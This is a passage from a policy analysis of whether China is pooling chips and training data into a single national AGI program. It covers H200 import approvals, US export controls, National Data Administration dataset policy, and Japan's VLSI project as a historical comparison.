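By then Beijing had begun to relax its restrictions on Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. Each company had to say how many it needed and why. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the total might be less than 200,000, under half of what the companies had requested. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

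This procedure could serve a single program well, because officials who know what every lab wants its chips for can give all the chips to one lab. An H200 is rated at about 1 petaflop. At 30% utilization, a lab with 200,000 of them could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in a little over six months, while a lab with 10,000 would need more than ten years.

The first deliveries looked like rationing because two fierce competitors received about the same number of chips. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, and a few other companies expected similar shipments, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report based on two anonymous sources.

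The US had cleared these companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers' sales. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) also reports that most of each company's allowance has to stay abroad. This is strong evidence against a program that is gathering chips. A government with such a program would want the best chips on its own territory, where it could requisition them and Washington could not cut them off.

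Chinese companies also arrange their own computing power abroad. Huxiu lists a five-year deal worth about $7 billion that lets Tencent use roughly 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia, and a ByteDance plan for about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. Moonshot and Zhipu have found foreign suppliers too. To cut off a rival lab, Beijing would have to block contracts like these as well as control imports, and there is no sign that it has done so to benefit one company.

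### Rules for state-funded data centers

In late 2025 the government reportedly ordered state-backed data centers to use only domestic AI chips. According to press reports, projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips they had already installed or cancel plans to buy them. An official catalogue of "secure and reliable" AI chips followed in May 2026. TMTPost reported that the catalogue left out chips from Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip company, because Samsung had made most of them.

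These rules determine whose chips a data center buys but not which lab uses them. They give Huawei and Cambricon guaranteed customers, a common aim of industrial policy. They also make state-funded sites less useful for a frontier training run in the short term, since Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's best. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably let its own data centers use the fastest chips they could get. One that expected the work to take ten years might accept slower chips now to avoid depending on an American supplier.

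The order to remove installed chips comes closest to the state taking chips from their owners, but its purpose was to replace a foreign brand. The other reports concern chips that had not yet been made or imported. Neither Nikkei Asia's report on SMIC nor The Straits Times' report on the H200 approvals describes officials ordering one company to lend or hand over chips to another.

### Two ways to distribute a million chips

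Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country made 600,000 AI chips last year and makes a million this year. Demand still exceeds supply, so officials decide who gets the chips. They can ration them by sector and company size, or send most of them to one lab.

| Recipient | Last year | This year, with rationing | This year, with a single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 100,000 | 170,000 | 700,000 |
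| Three rival labs, each | 100,000 | 150,000 | about 33,000 |
| Telecom carriers and city computing centers | 120,000 | 230,000 | 120,000 |
| Factories, hospitals and other users | 80,000 | 150,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With rationing, Lab A does slightly better than its rivals, but every group gets more chips than last year. The effective number of labs, counting only this year's chips for the four labs, stays at about 4. Under the single program, it falls to 1.3, and each rival gets a third of its earlier supply even though the country is making far more chips.

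The difference would greatly affect training time. If each chip is as fast as an Ascend 910C and Lab A puts all its new chips in one place, 700,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about ten weeks at 30% utilization, while 170,000 would take more than nine months.

Some cases fall in between. If Lab A received 400,000 chips and each rival 120,000, Lab A would have a large lead, but its rivals would still be growing. A rich customer could get that result by ordering early, without help from the state. DeepSeek's order looks more like this case than like the last column of the table.

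### Which published figures could tell them apart

Huawei's output and market share could be the same whether or not the state directs who receives its chips, so the most commonly quoted figures are of little use here. The buyers' accounts are more informative. Tencent, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax are listed companies and publish their spending, which would probably fall or go to worse substitutes if the state cut their supply of chips. Cambricon and other listed chipmakers disclose how much of their revenue comes from their largest customers, though they don't always name them. DeepSeek's planned prospectus should give some idea of what it pays for computing and to whom. Chip rental prices would also help, because diverting 700,000 chips to one lab would raise prices for everyone else.

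The figures available in December 2026 fit rationing better. The News International, citing Reuters, reports that the big companies are setting their own chip budgets for 2027. Tencent expects Huawei to remain its largest domestic supplier, ByteDance will keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon while spending more on its own designs, and Alibaba is putting more money into T-Head. Companies that expected the state to divert Huawei's chips to a competitor would probably not plan this way.

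TMTPost, however, quotes an industry insider who said that ByteDance turned to a small chipmaker, Iluvatar CoreX, because Huawei could not deliver and Cambricon had only just resumed supply. This could mean someone else had priority for Huawei's chips, but a general shortage would have the same effect. If Huawei's total deliveries were rising while its deliveries to ByteDance fell, a shortage would be a poor explanation, but neither figure is public.

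Tighter US export rules can also lead a company to cut its plans, which could be mistaken for a sign that the government is favoring a rival lab. In November, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that the company might lower its long-term target for data center capacity. He was speaking days after the US had tightened its rules, a change that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said "sets everyone back in China". Under a single program, the favored lab's supply would have grown while its rivals cut back.

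## Export controls as another explanation for pooled computing

US export controls may explain both much of China's pooling of computing power and individual companies' smaller plans. When chips are scarce, any government has reason to share them, ration them and put idle machines to use, whatever it thinks of AGI. The linked data centers and the rationing could therefore be responses to a shortage rather than parts of a national AGI program.

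### The argument from scarce chips

In DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, Kendra Schaefer made this argument about the national computing network and two other policies. Central planners are taking more control over where new data centers go, to prevent wasteful local projects. Beijing also wants organizations to move from their own server rooms to public clouds, such as Alibaba's and Huawei's.

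Schaefer cited figures from CAICT, the state research institute, that put cloud use at about 28% in China and about 60% in the United States. These figures measure how widely organizations use the cloud, not how busy the chips are, but the two are related. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten hospitals each need 100 chips at their busiest hour and 30 on average. If each hospital buys its own, they need 1,000 chips in total, and about 700 are idle on average. If their busy hours differ, a shared cloud with 500 chips could serve all ten. That would free 500 chips for other users without any new production.

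Moving to the cloud consolidates computing power by putting machines under fewer owners. But one of the main beneficiaries would be Alibaba, which trains models that compete with DeepSeek's. A government gathering chips for one lab would have little reason to send customers and revenue to that lab's rival.

Schaefer also argued that officials would focus on reducing waste because the state can directly change how data centers are built and used, but can do little more to speed up advanced chipmaking, which she considers an engineering problem.

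### US measures since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. The table lists the measures that matter most for Chinese labs. Most of the details up to early 2026 come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) and its *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Caixin Global (2025) dates the H20 license requirement to April 2025.

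| Date | US measure | Effect on Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Nvidia offered the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Controls on the A800 and H800 too | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
| January 2025 | Zhipu added to the Entity List | Suppliers needed a license to sell to Zhipu |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Nvidia could no longer sell it freely |
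| Summer 2025 | H20 sales approved, with 15% of proceeds for the US government | Chinese officials discouraged purchases |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case, with a 25% tariff | Small deliveries by August 2026 |
| November 2026 | License requirement for chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies | Labs may lose much of their computing abroad |

In May 2026 BIS also issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign units need licenses to buy advanced chips. Lawyers cited in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) said this was mostly a clarification. Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips.

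The November rule targets these rentals. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers data centers that give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Operators can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among linked sites, because BIS counts data centers that share work as one.

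The rule took effect on November 19. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned users.

### What an Entity List entry does to a lab

BIS can also restrict exports to a single company. In January 2025 it added ten Zhipu companies to the Entity List, making Zhipu the first Chinese developer of large language models on the list, according to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*. BIS said in its Federal Register notice (2025) that Zhipu's research advanced China's military modernization. Suppliers now need a license to sell Zhipu anything covered by US export rules, and BIS denies these licenses by default.

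A listing pushes a lab toward domestic chips because it restricts purchases that competitors can still make. In early 2025, other Chinese labs could buy H20s without a license, but a supplier selling to Zhipu would probably have needed one. Foreign suppliers may also avoid a listed customer altogether because a mistake could bring penalties.

Export controls also push labs toward state money, but less directly. The Entity List doesn't prohibit investment, but private backers, which in Zhipu's case had included Alibaba and Tencent (Malay Mail, 2025), may worry about a company that can't freely buy equipment. Separate US rules also restrict American investment in some Chinese AI companies. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society field report from July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that central and local governments were both seeking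 shares in startups. Companies with plans abroad often resisted, because state ownership can count against them there. A company on the Entity List that Washington already links to the Chinese military has less to lose, and so less reason to refuse state investors.

Huawei was already on the Entity List when it sold its phone brand Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS didn't add Honor to the list, so Honor could work with American suppliers again. An observer who didn't know about the export controls might have mistaken the sale for the start of a state phone program.

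The evidence from Zhipu is mixed. State-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into it in March 2025, two months after the US added it to the Entity List, but state funds had backed it before. Government bodies also hold a much larger share of Moonshot, which was not part of that listing, than of Zhipu. So an Entity List entry can't be the main reason state money reaches Chinese labs.

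Zhipu said at the time that it had the core technology it needed and that the listing would not significantly affect its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 more than quadrupled from a year earlier. Zhipu has since trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, though it has also found computing power abroad. Paul Triolo, one of the Asia Society contributors, thinks Zhipu is more likely to rent Ascend capacity from Huawei or a state-owned cloud than to run one of Huawei's largest systems itself. If it rents from a state-owned cloud, a private lab will be training on state-owned machines partly because of the US listing.

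### Which came first

China launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in February 2022, almost eight months before the first broad chip controls, so the controls can't explain why it created the data center hubs. A sudden race for AGI is a poor explanation too, because the launch came nine months before ChatGPT.

The controls more plausibly explain what China did with the hubs later. CAICT and China Telecom presented their scheduling platform eight months after the October 2022 rules, and the NDRC encouraged computing vouchers two months after the October 2023 rules. Triolo noted in DigiChina's forum that officials had written the previous Five-Year Plan before the controls and had treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernization. The 2026 plan supports computing rentals and government purchases of computing services, both of which help a country make better use of limited computing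 power.

However, ChatGPT greatly increased the demand for chips over the same period, and local governments had left many data centers half empty. Officials might have built a scheduling platform to fill them even if Nvidia had been free to sell China any chip. Stockpiling also makes it harder to link a shortage to a particular rule. The Congressional Research Service points out that companies can often see a new rule coming and buy ahead, so a shortage may begin months after the rule that caused it.

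### What happened when the controls loosened

Washington's relaxation of the export controls did not really test whether they were the main reason for pooling. If they were, easier access to chips should have made pooling less necessary, but Beijing kept most of the newly permitted chips out.

Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China by February 24, 2026, two months after President Trump decided to allow sales, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Their total rated output is about 600 EFLOPS, more than a quarter of China's total AI computing capacity in June. At around $25,000 each, they would cost $15 billion, but Nvidia reported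 only $2.4 billion of such sales to China in the quarter that ended in October, so the number may be too high or most of the chips may still have been unsold. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without saying why.

China's chip shortage is therefore partly Beijing's own choice. That choice, like the reported order to remove foreign chips from state-funded data centers, counts against a crash program for AGI. Pooling could still be a response to scarcity, because a government that restricts imports has even more reason to use its existing chips well.

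The domestic supply of chips grew quickly, and the national marketplace grew with it. If scarcity was the reason for sharing, more chips should have led to less of it, unless demand also rose. Demand did rise, and two of the state carriers reported little idle capacity, so chips may have been as hard to get as before.

### What happened when they tightened

Until November, labs coped with the controls largely by getting computing power abroad. Graylin and colleagues describe the shortage of computing power as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Most frontier training still relied on Nvidia's Blackwell chips or similar hardware, which labs used through partners outside China. Engineers told Graylin's team that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind and that adapting models to Chinese chips took a lot of staff time. So the controls had led labs to make separate deals abroad,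 which is nearly the opposite of consolidation.

The Asia Society report also found that the field of AI models had narrowed. The 2025 conference displayed more than 100, and the number had fallen dramatically by 2026. The contributors connect this with economic pressures, including how little Chinese customers pay for text-based AI services. They don't attribute it to a government plan.

The November rule threatens Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Martin Lau of Tencent said the rule would probably affect when the company could train its next models.

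Companies have responded by looking for Chinese chips. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*, the brokerage Orient Securities found that leading developers planned to adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster. Brokerages have an interest in promoting this view to investors, but Lau also expects Chinese companies to depend on domestic chips in the long run. No one has reported that officials responded to the rule by reserving chips for one lab, but only about two weeks have passed, and the deadline for existing data centers is more than two months away.

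Signs of consolidation will probably increase in 2027 even if Beijing's aims don't change. Labs that lose machines in Malaysia will compete for space in Chinese data centers, many of which are state-owned. Triolo expected state-backed clouds and telecom carriers to be among the first users of Huawei's new Atlas 950 system, which links up to 8,192 chips. He expected labs with reliable access to Nvidia chips to adopt it later. If those labs lose that access, they may have to rent computing power from the carriers.

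The rule could make one lab look favored when nobody has favored it. Suppose three labs have 100,000 chips each. The first keeps all its chips in China, while the other two keep half of theirs abroad and lose that half. The first lab's share rises from a third to a half, and the effective number of labs falls from 3 to about 2.7. DeepSeek, which has ordered a very large number of Huawei chips, might gain on its rivals in this way.

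### Where the two explanations lead to different results

A shortage and a single national program would both lead to shared machines and official rationing, so Triolo's account of the government helping to allocate SMIC's capacity fits either explanation. The table compares what we would expect to see under each in five situations.

| Situation | Response to a shortage | Single program | Evidence by December 2026 |
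|---|---|---|---|
| Machines are idle | Any paying customer can use them | The program takes large sites and ignores small ones | Thousands of customers use the marketplace |
| Machines are busy | Customers stay, or many users share the cuts | Customers have to leave so that one lab can move in | No known evictions |
| Supply improves | Rationing eases | The favored lab's share keeps growing | Unclear, because demand rose too |
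| Supply worsens | Most labs cut back | The favored lab keeps growing | Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays or smaller plans |
| Better foreign chips become available | The government lets companies buy them | The government brings them home for the program | Beijing blocked most of them |

As with the national network and the carriers' data centers, the best test would be whether officials evict labs from machines they are already using. A chip shortage alone gives officials no reason to remove Moonshot from a full data center and give its place to DeepSeek.

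If sharing falls after chip supply improves, that would be good evidence that scarcity had caused the sharing, but continued sharing would be much weaker evidence for a program. Schaefer expects an efficient computing system to benefit China however the controls turn out, and companies that have moved to the cloud are unlikely to return to their own server rooms just because chips are cheaper. Since sharing could stay high with or without a program, how the chips are divided among labs is more useful evidence.

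How Beijing distributes the H200s in Hong Kong may offer a further test. If it lets them in to replace the computing power labs have lost abroad, it could divide them among many companies, as it did with the first deliveries, or send most of them to one. A batch of 600,000 chips would be enough to change which lab leads.

### Why scarcity can also favor a single program

The shortage doesn't rule out a national AGI program, because it also gives a government a reason to start one. A state with plenty of chips can let five labs each train a very large model, but if chips are scarce, dividing them may leave no lab with enough. For example, a cluster of 100,000 Ascend 910C cards would need about 16 months for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. If the cards were split evenly among five labs, each lab would need more than six and a half years for the same run.

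South Korea's contestants made a similar argument to their government, favoring concentrating resources over giving each team more chips. The Manhattan Project also got priority for materials when many wartime projects needed them.

Scarcity also makes choosing the wrong lab more damaging. A government that puts nearly all its chips into one lab has few left if that lab's approach fails, and Chinese officials have no reliable way to know which lab will succeed. This may be one reason to keep several labs running, even for leaders who badly want AGI.

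Scarcity makes a single program somewhat more likely before any pooling appears, but it also makes pooling weaker evidence of one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without a shortage an observer gives a single program a 10% chance, and expects pooling 40% of the time under such a program and 10% of the time under industrial policy. The likelihood ratio is 4, so seeing pooling raises the estimate to about 31%. Now suppose that a shortage raises the starting estimate to 15%, but that pooling would occur 90% of the time under a single program and 75% of the time without one. The ratio is then only 1.2, and seeing pooling raises the estimate to about 17%.

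## State pooling of training data

Unlike chips, training data can serve any number of labs at once. If officials give 100,000 chips to DeepSeek, Moonshot can't have them, but both companies could receive copies of the same medical records. A shortage therefore never forces a government to choose which lab gets its data, so giving it to one lab and refusing the others would be a deliberate choice. That would be much better evidence of a single AGI program than sharing the data with every developer, which is ordinary support for a sector.

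### What the National Data Administration controls

*China to speed up development of nationwide computing network* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the 2026 work plan of the National Data Administration (NDA) covers the national computing network, datasets for AI and a national data market.

Hospitals, courts, ministries and companies hold the data that the National Data Administration (NDA) wants them to share, and the internet regulator still supervises personal information and data security. In April 2026 the NDA published a draft of its main policy on AI data, the *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026). The draft gives the NDA "the overall coordination role" and makes local governments responsible for their own areas. It encourages, but does not require, the leading company in each supply chain to open its datasets to the rest of its industry.

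The final version came out in June. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) explains its central idea, a system that is "physically distributed but logically centralized". Owners keep their data, and suppliers can publish datasets on a national platform, on trial since April 29, where developers can search for them. Chinese planners were already using the same phrase in 2015 for sharing data between government departments, so the idea can't have come from a recent race for AGI.

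Hoffman sees the plan as a tool of political control as well as economic policy. Better-connected records also help the police and the social credit system, which rates how well people and companies follow the rules. The final list of 19 sectors supports her view because it includes social credit, which was missing from the 18 sectors in the April draft. The plan does centralize data, but a government that wanted to watch its citizens more closely would do that with or without an AGI program.

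### How a data exchange works

The state also supervises marketplaces for data, called data exchanges. A seller must first show that it obtained the data legally and has the right to sell it. The exchange verifies the seller and lists a description of the product. A buyer explains how it will use the data, and the two sides agree on a price.

The simplest product on a data exchange is a file containing a fixed copy of the data. The seller can also offer an API, a software connection that lets the buyer query the data without receiving the full dataset. The exchange keeps an audit trail of the transaction. The first trade on Shanghai's exchange, in November 2021, was between the city's power company and the bank ICBC. The product used companies' electricity consumption to help the bank judge borrowers. This is typical of what exchanges were set up to sell and has little to do with training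 a frontier model.

The audit trail lets officials find out who bought what. Hoffman points out that the Data Security Law of 2021 also requires exchanges to give data to the police and state security agencies on demand. The law doesn't give AI labs a similar right.

### Why the exchanges traded so little

The first exchange was set up in 2014 in Guiyang, in the southwest. Its managers predicted that daily trading would reach 10 billion yuan within a few years, but trading fell far short of that. Newer exchanges have done better. Shanghai's reported about 1.1 billion yuan ($155 million) of trades in 2023, and Shenzhen's cumulative total had reached about 6.5 billion yuan by the end of that year. Such totals can include deals that companies negotiated elsewhere and only registered with the exchange. They are also tiny compared with China's data industry, which was worth 6.78 trillion yuan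 in 2025 according to GDN Online (2026), though most of that is software.

Data is hard to sell because buyers can't judge its quality without seeing it, and once they have seen all of it, they no longer need to pay. The first customer may also resell copies. For years it was unclear who owned data that one company had collected about another company's customers, and the NDA still plans, in its draft, to clarify this by separating the rights to hold data, use it and run a business with it. Companies that already trust each other can avoid the paperwork by dealing directly.

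Public bodies have their own reasons not to share data. Wang, He and Zheng (2026), in *人工智能公共语料库建设、共享与开放*, studied how Chinese local governments share public text collections for AI. They found that some officials didn't understand what was wanted, while others had no incentive to share, lacked the skills or feared being blamed for a leak. They describe the effort as still early and exploratory.

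In July 2026 the NDA's deputy head, Yu Ying, was still talking about building a consensus on "paying for high-quality data", according to 东方财富网's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12万个* (2026). The agency is also testing sales priced by the token. It would have little need to persuade anyone to pay for data if it could take it from unwilling owners.

### The public datasets meant for AI

The NDA's biggest AI project is its program of "high-quality datasets", meaning data cleaned and prepared so that developers can train models on it directly. Hoffman cites an official total of 35,000 datasets with 400 petabytes (400,000 terabytes) of data in June 2025. A year later the total was about 120,000 datasets with 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). By August it had passed 126,000 datasets and 1,815 petabytes. Some of the growth is probably existing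 data that local officials have relabeled, since they have an incentive to report progress.

金融界's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026), which an AI system wrote from official data, reports that the national platform had published only about 1,700 datasets by August. If that is right, the platform holds little more than 1% of the more than 126,000 datasets counted nationwide. Owners may share others privately or through local platforms, but the national total is mostly a count of separate collections rather than a single pool.

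The work is also spread across many organizations and cities. In 2025 the NDA and 26 ministries chose 72 lead organizations for 140 dataset projects, and seven cities that specialize in data labeling helped develop 260 models, according to Xinhua's *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (2025). Beijing's city government publishes lists of the data developers want. One list, 北京市经济和信息化局's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), includes first-person videos of hands handling objects, three-dimensional design files and recordings from robot grippers. One entry requires 99% labeling accuracy and blurred faces.

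The national standards also set political requirements. Hoffman lists five marks of a good dataset, including large scale, strong security and a "correct" viewpoint. Data may not violate "socialist core values", discriminate or infringe other people's rights. These rules apply to any developer's training data, so they don't show which lab the state prefers.

The Five-Year Plan adds national AI text collections (corpora) and a framework for the reasonable use of training data, as Paul Triolo noted in DigiChina. It also promises companies more scientific data from state-funded projects. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy at CSET, asked in the same forum who would decide which companies get that data, and how much. The plan leaves this open, and the answer could matter for collections such as AoCang, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched in July 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese Academy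 of Sciences releases sci-tech corpus AoCang* (2026) describes a large body of research papers, patents, books and scientific data, with tailored datasets for commercial spaceflight, manufacturing and biomedicine. If the academy gave the full collection to only one lab, that would be a meaningful sign of a national AGI program.

The Chinese Internet Basic Corpus has clearer rules. The internet regulator, not the NDA, guides the project, and a cybersecurity association and the national internet emergency center run it. Version 4.0, released on September 15, 2026, contains 120 gigabytes of data, according to 网易's *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026). Baidu, iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu helped build it, and users can download or request the data after registering and passing a verification check, according to IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，120GB数据量助力大模型训练和AI发展* (2026). The three companies'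 competitors can therefore use it too.

The name is easy to confuse with CCI4.0, a much larger dataset from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CCI4.0*, put its size at about 35 terabytes, of which only 5.2 terabytes is Chinese web text. The largest part, 22.5 terabytes, is English text from Nemotron-CC, a public dataset from the American company Nvidia.

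### How the public text compares with the labs' own

Chinese labs sometimes publish how many tokens they trained a model on, which makes a rough comparison possible. A Chinese character usually takes up three bytes, and a token covers about one and a half characters. The Basic Corpus therefore contains:

120 gigabytes ÷ 3 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 27 billion tokens

The table applies the same rate of 4.5 bytes per token to the other collections.

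| Text | Size | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0 | 120 gigabytes | about 27 billion |
| Chinese web text in CCI4.0 | 5.2 terabytes | about 1.2 trillion |
| Training data for DeepSeek's V3 (2024) | about 67 terabytes | 14.8 trillion |
| Training data for Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) | about 160 terabytes | 36 trillion |

The Basic Corpus is less than 0.2% of the training data DeepSeek used for V3 and less than 0.1% of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. If the corpus's 120 gigabytes are compressed, the true share could be several times higher, but it would still be very small. A lab might value the text for being clean and politically safe, but no lab could train a frontier model on it alone.

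The NDA's industry datasets total 1,815 petabytes, and all of Qwen3's training text would fill less than a ten-thousandth of that. Most of the data must be something other than text, such as video, medical scans and sensor readings, which the NDA seeks in its draft policy. This data is more useful for robots and factory software than for a large language model. It could still matter to BIGAI's researchers, who don't expect AI to become general through text alone. The draft also mentions datasets for long-range reasoning and for "world models", which predict how an environment will change, but these are two items in a policy that also covers tourism, weather forecasting and housing.

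### Whether one lab gets data that others can't

Three things would suggest a single program: exclusive access to state data, an order for a private company to hand over its users' data, and health, court or industrial records that one lab receives and others are refused. As of early December 2026, no case of any of these involving a frontier lab is publicly known.

As members of the 2017 "national team", iFlytek and Tencent got access to courts and public medical data. This is the nearest precedent for state pooling of training data, but neither company's access was for building general AI.

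In October 2026, the government proposed export controls that would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on "national key sensitive data", according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The wording suggests that such models exist or that officials expect them to. If they do exist, the developer with permission to train them could be a frontier lab, but it could equally be a contractor that builds software for the police or the power grid.

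Private companies probably hold the most valuable data for improving chatbots. ByteDance has users' conversations with its chatbot Doubao, and Tencent has the public articles on WeChat. If officials made ByteDance give those conversations to DeepSeek, that would be as strong evidence of a national AGI program as if they took ByteDance's chips.

Pooling data would also be harder to detect than pooling computing power. A lab that takes over a data center displaces its customers, but copying a database displaces nobody, so a lack of complaints is weaker evidence that data has not been pooled. Outsiders would have to rely on leaks, on a rival that applied for the same records and was refused, or on a model that suddenly performed far better than its competitors on a subject such as Chinese hospital cases.

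### Keeping weights and data from foreigners

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) connects this with fears about the models' hacking abilities, and notes that the United States had briefly put similar controls on Anthropic's newest products in June. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* relays a Financial Times report that the Ministry of Commerce had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending key training data abroad and on letting foreigners download model weights. Foreign customers would still be able to use the models online.

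Chinese lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that month that the government had not pressed them to close their models. But on October 16 the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted, and that the commerce ministry called the revision routine. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft covers top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents and large computing clusters. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the draft treats transferring a technology differently from selling access to a service.

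Controls on sending data abroad don't change who holds data within the country. If ten Chinese labs each hold their own data and none may export it, there are still ten separate collections. These controls are easy to confuse with pooling because both involve the state taking charge of data. In a similar American debate, Lawfare criticizes Washington for restricting chip sales to China while ignoring the American companies that supply training data. Limiting those data sales would not indicate a plan to merge OpenAI with Google.

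Limits on data exports could still lead to consolidation indirectly. Many Chinese labs have been training in foreign data centers, which they can't do if the data has to stay in China. They would then need more computing power there, some of it from state-owned carriers. The new American rule on remote access pushes them in the same direction.

Controls on weights, by contrast, would reduce sharing among Chinese labs, which learn from one another's open models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, built Intern-S1 on Alibaba's Qwen3. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights to keep them from foreigners, Chinese developers would lose them too. To pool its labs' work, the government would need a second rule requiring Alibaba to give the weights to other Chinese labs. Nobody has reported such a proposal.

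## Japan's VLSI and Fifth Generation projects and how foreigners read them

In the early 1980s many Western experts believed that Japan had organized its computer companies into a national effort to lead the world in AI. The project they feared, the Fifth Generation, had little commercial effect, and Western governments spent several times as much responding to it as Japan spent on it. Japan's earlier VLSI project, however, had helped Japanese companies overtake American ones in memory chips. Both projects ended long ago, so analysts can now check which signs pointed to the right answer.

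### Five rivals and one laboratory

The earlier project dealt with very large-scale integration (VLSI), putting a hundred thousand or more transistors on one chip. In 1975 the Japanese industry expected IBM to release a new line of computers with VLSI chips by about 1980. Leaders of Japan's ruling party thought the country had too many computer makers to compete and wanted to unify them.

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI, not to be confused with China's MIIT) had already tried to consolidate Japan's computer industry. According to *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray 1993), MITI offered six computer makers money in 1971 to combine into two or three groups. The companies resisted, the finance ministry cut MITI's budget, and the mergers never happened. The six did form three pairs for a research project, but the partners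 quarreled and stayed independent.

In 1976 MITI settled for a four-year research association of five companies: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara 1983), which drew on interviews and the association's records, put the cost at about 70 billion yen ($288 million). The government supplied 30 billion yen of this as interest-free loans. The money let the companies double or triple their research on the relevant technology, so a company that stayed out risked falling behind.

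The joint laboratory occupied a wing of NEC's research center in Kawasaki and had about 100 researchers. Its head, Yasuo Tarui, came from a MITI laboratory. He listed the researchers he wanted and asked the companies to lend them. The researchers worked on problems that all five companies shared, such as drawing finer circuits with electron beams and keeping silicon wafers from warping.

The companies did the work closest to their products in other laboratories. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi set up one group laboratory, and NEC and Toshiba set up another. Each group spread its work over its members' own sites, and little information passed between them.

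Even the joint laboratory took a lot of persuasion. The companies argued for about half a year over where to put it. The project's managing director, retired MITI official Masato Nebashi, wrote in a 1980 magazine article that he had spent four years drinking with the researchers as often as he could, so that they would become friends and talk to one another. When the project ended, every researcher went back to his own company.

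### What the project contributed

By 1980 the association had built three kinds of electron-beam machine and filed more than 1,000 patent applications. Japanese companies were making chips with features 1.5 microns wide, which put them among the world leaders. Foreign suppliers' share of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment had fallen from 70% or 80% to about half. By the mid-1980s Japan was taking the lead in memory chips, and in 1985 Intel stopped making the type of memory chip it had built its business on.

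Sakakibara gives most of the credit to the joint laboratory, because it got competitors' engineers to exchange ideas. But researchers from different companies jointly made only 16% of the inventions in the patent applications. His main sources had also run the project or worked in it, so they had reason to think well of it.

Ray is more cautious. He cites the political scientist Daniel Okimoto, who found that the joint laboratory did only a small part of the research and that the companies would probably have made the same advances anyway, but later. A director of one of the laboratories recalled that NEC and Toshiba's group received much more money than the joint laboratory.

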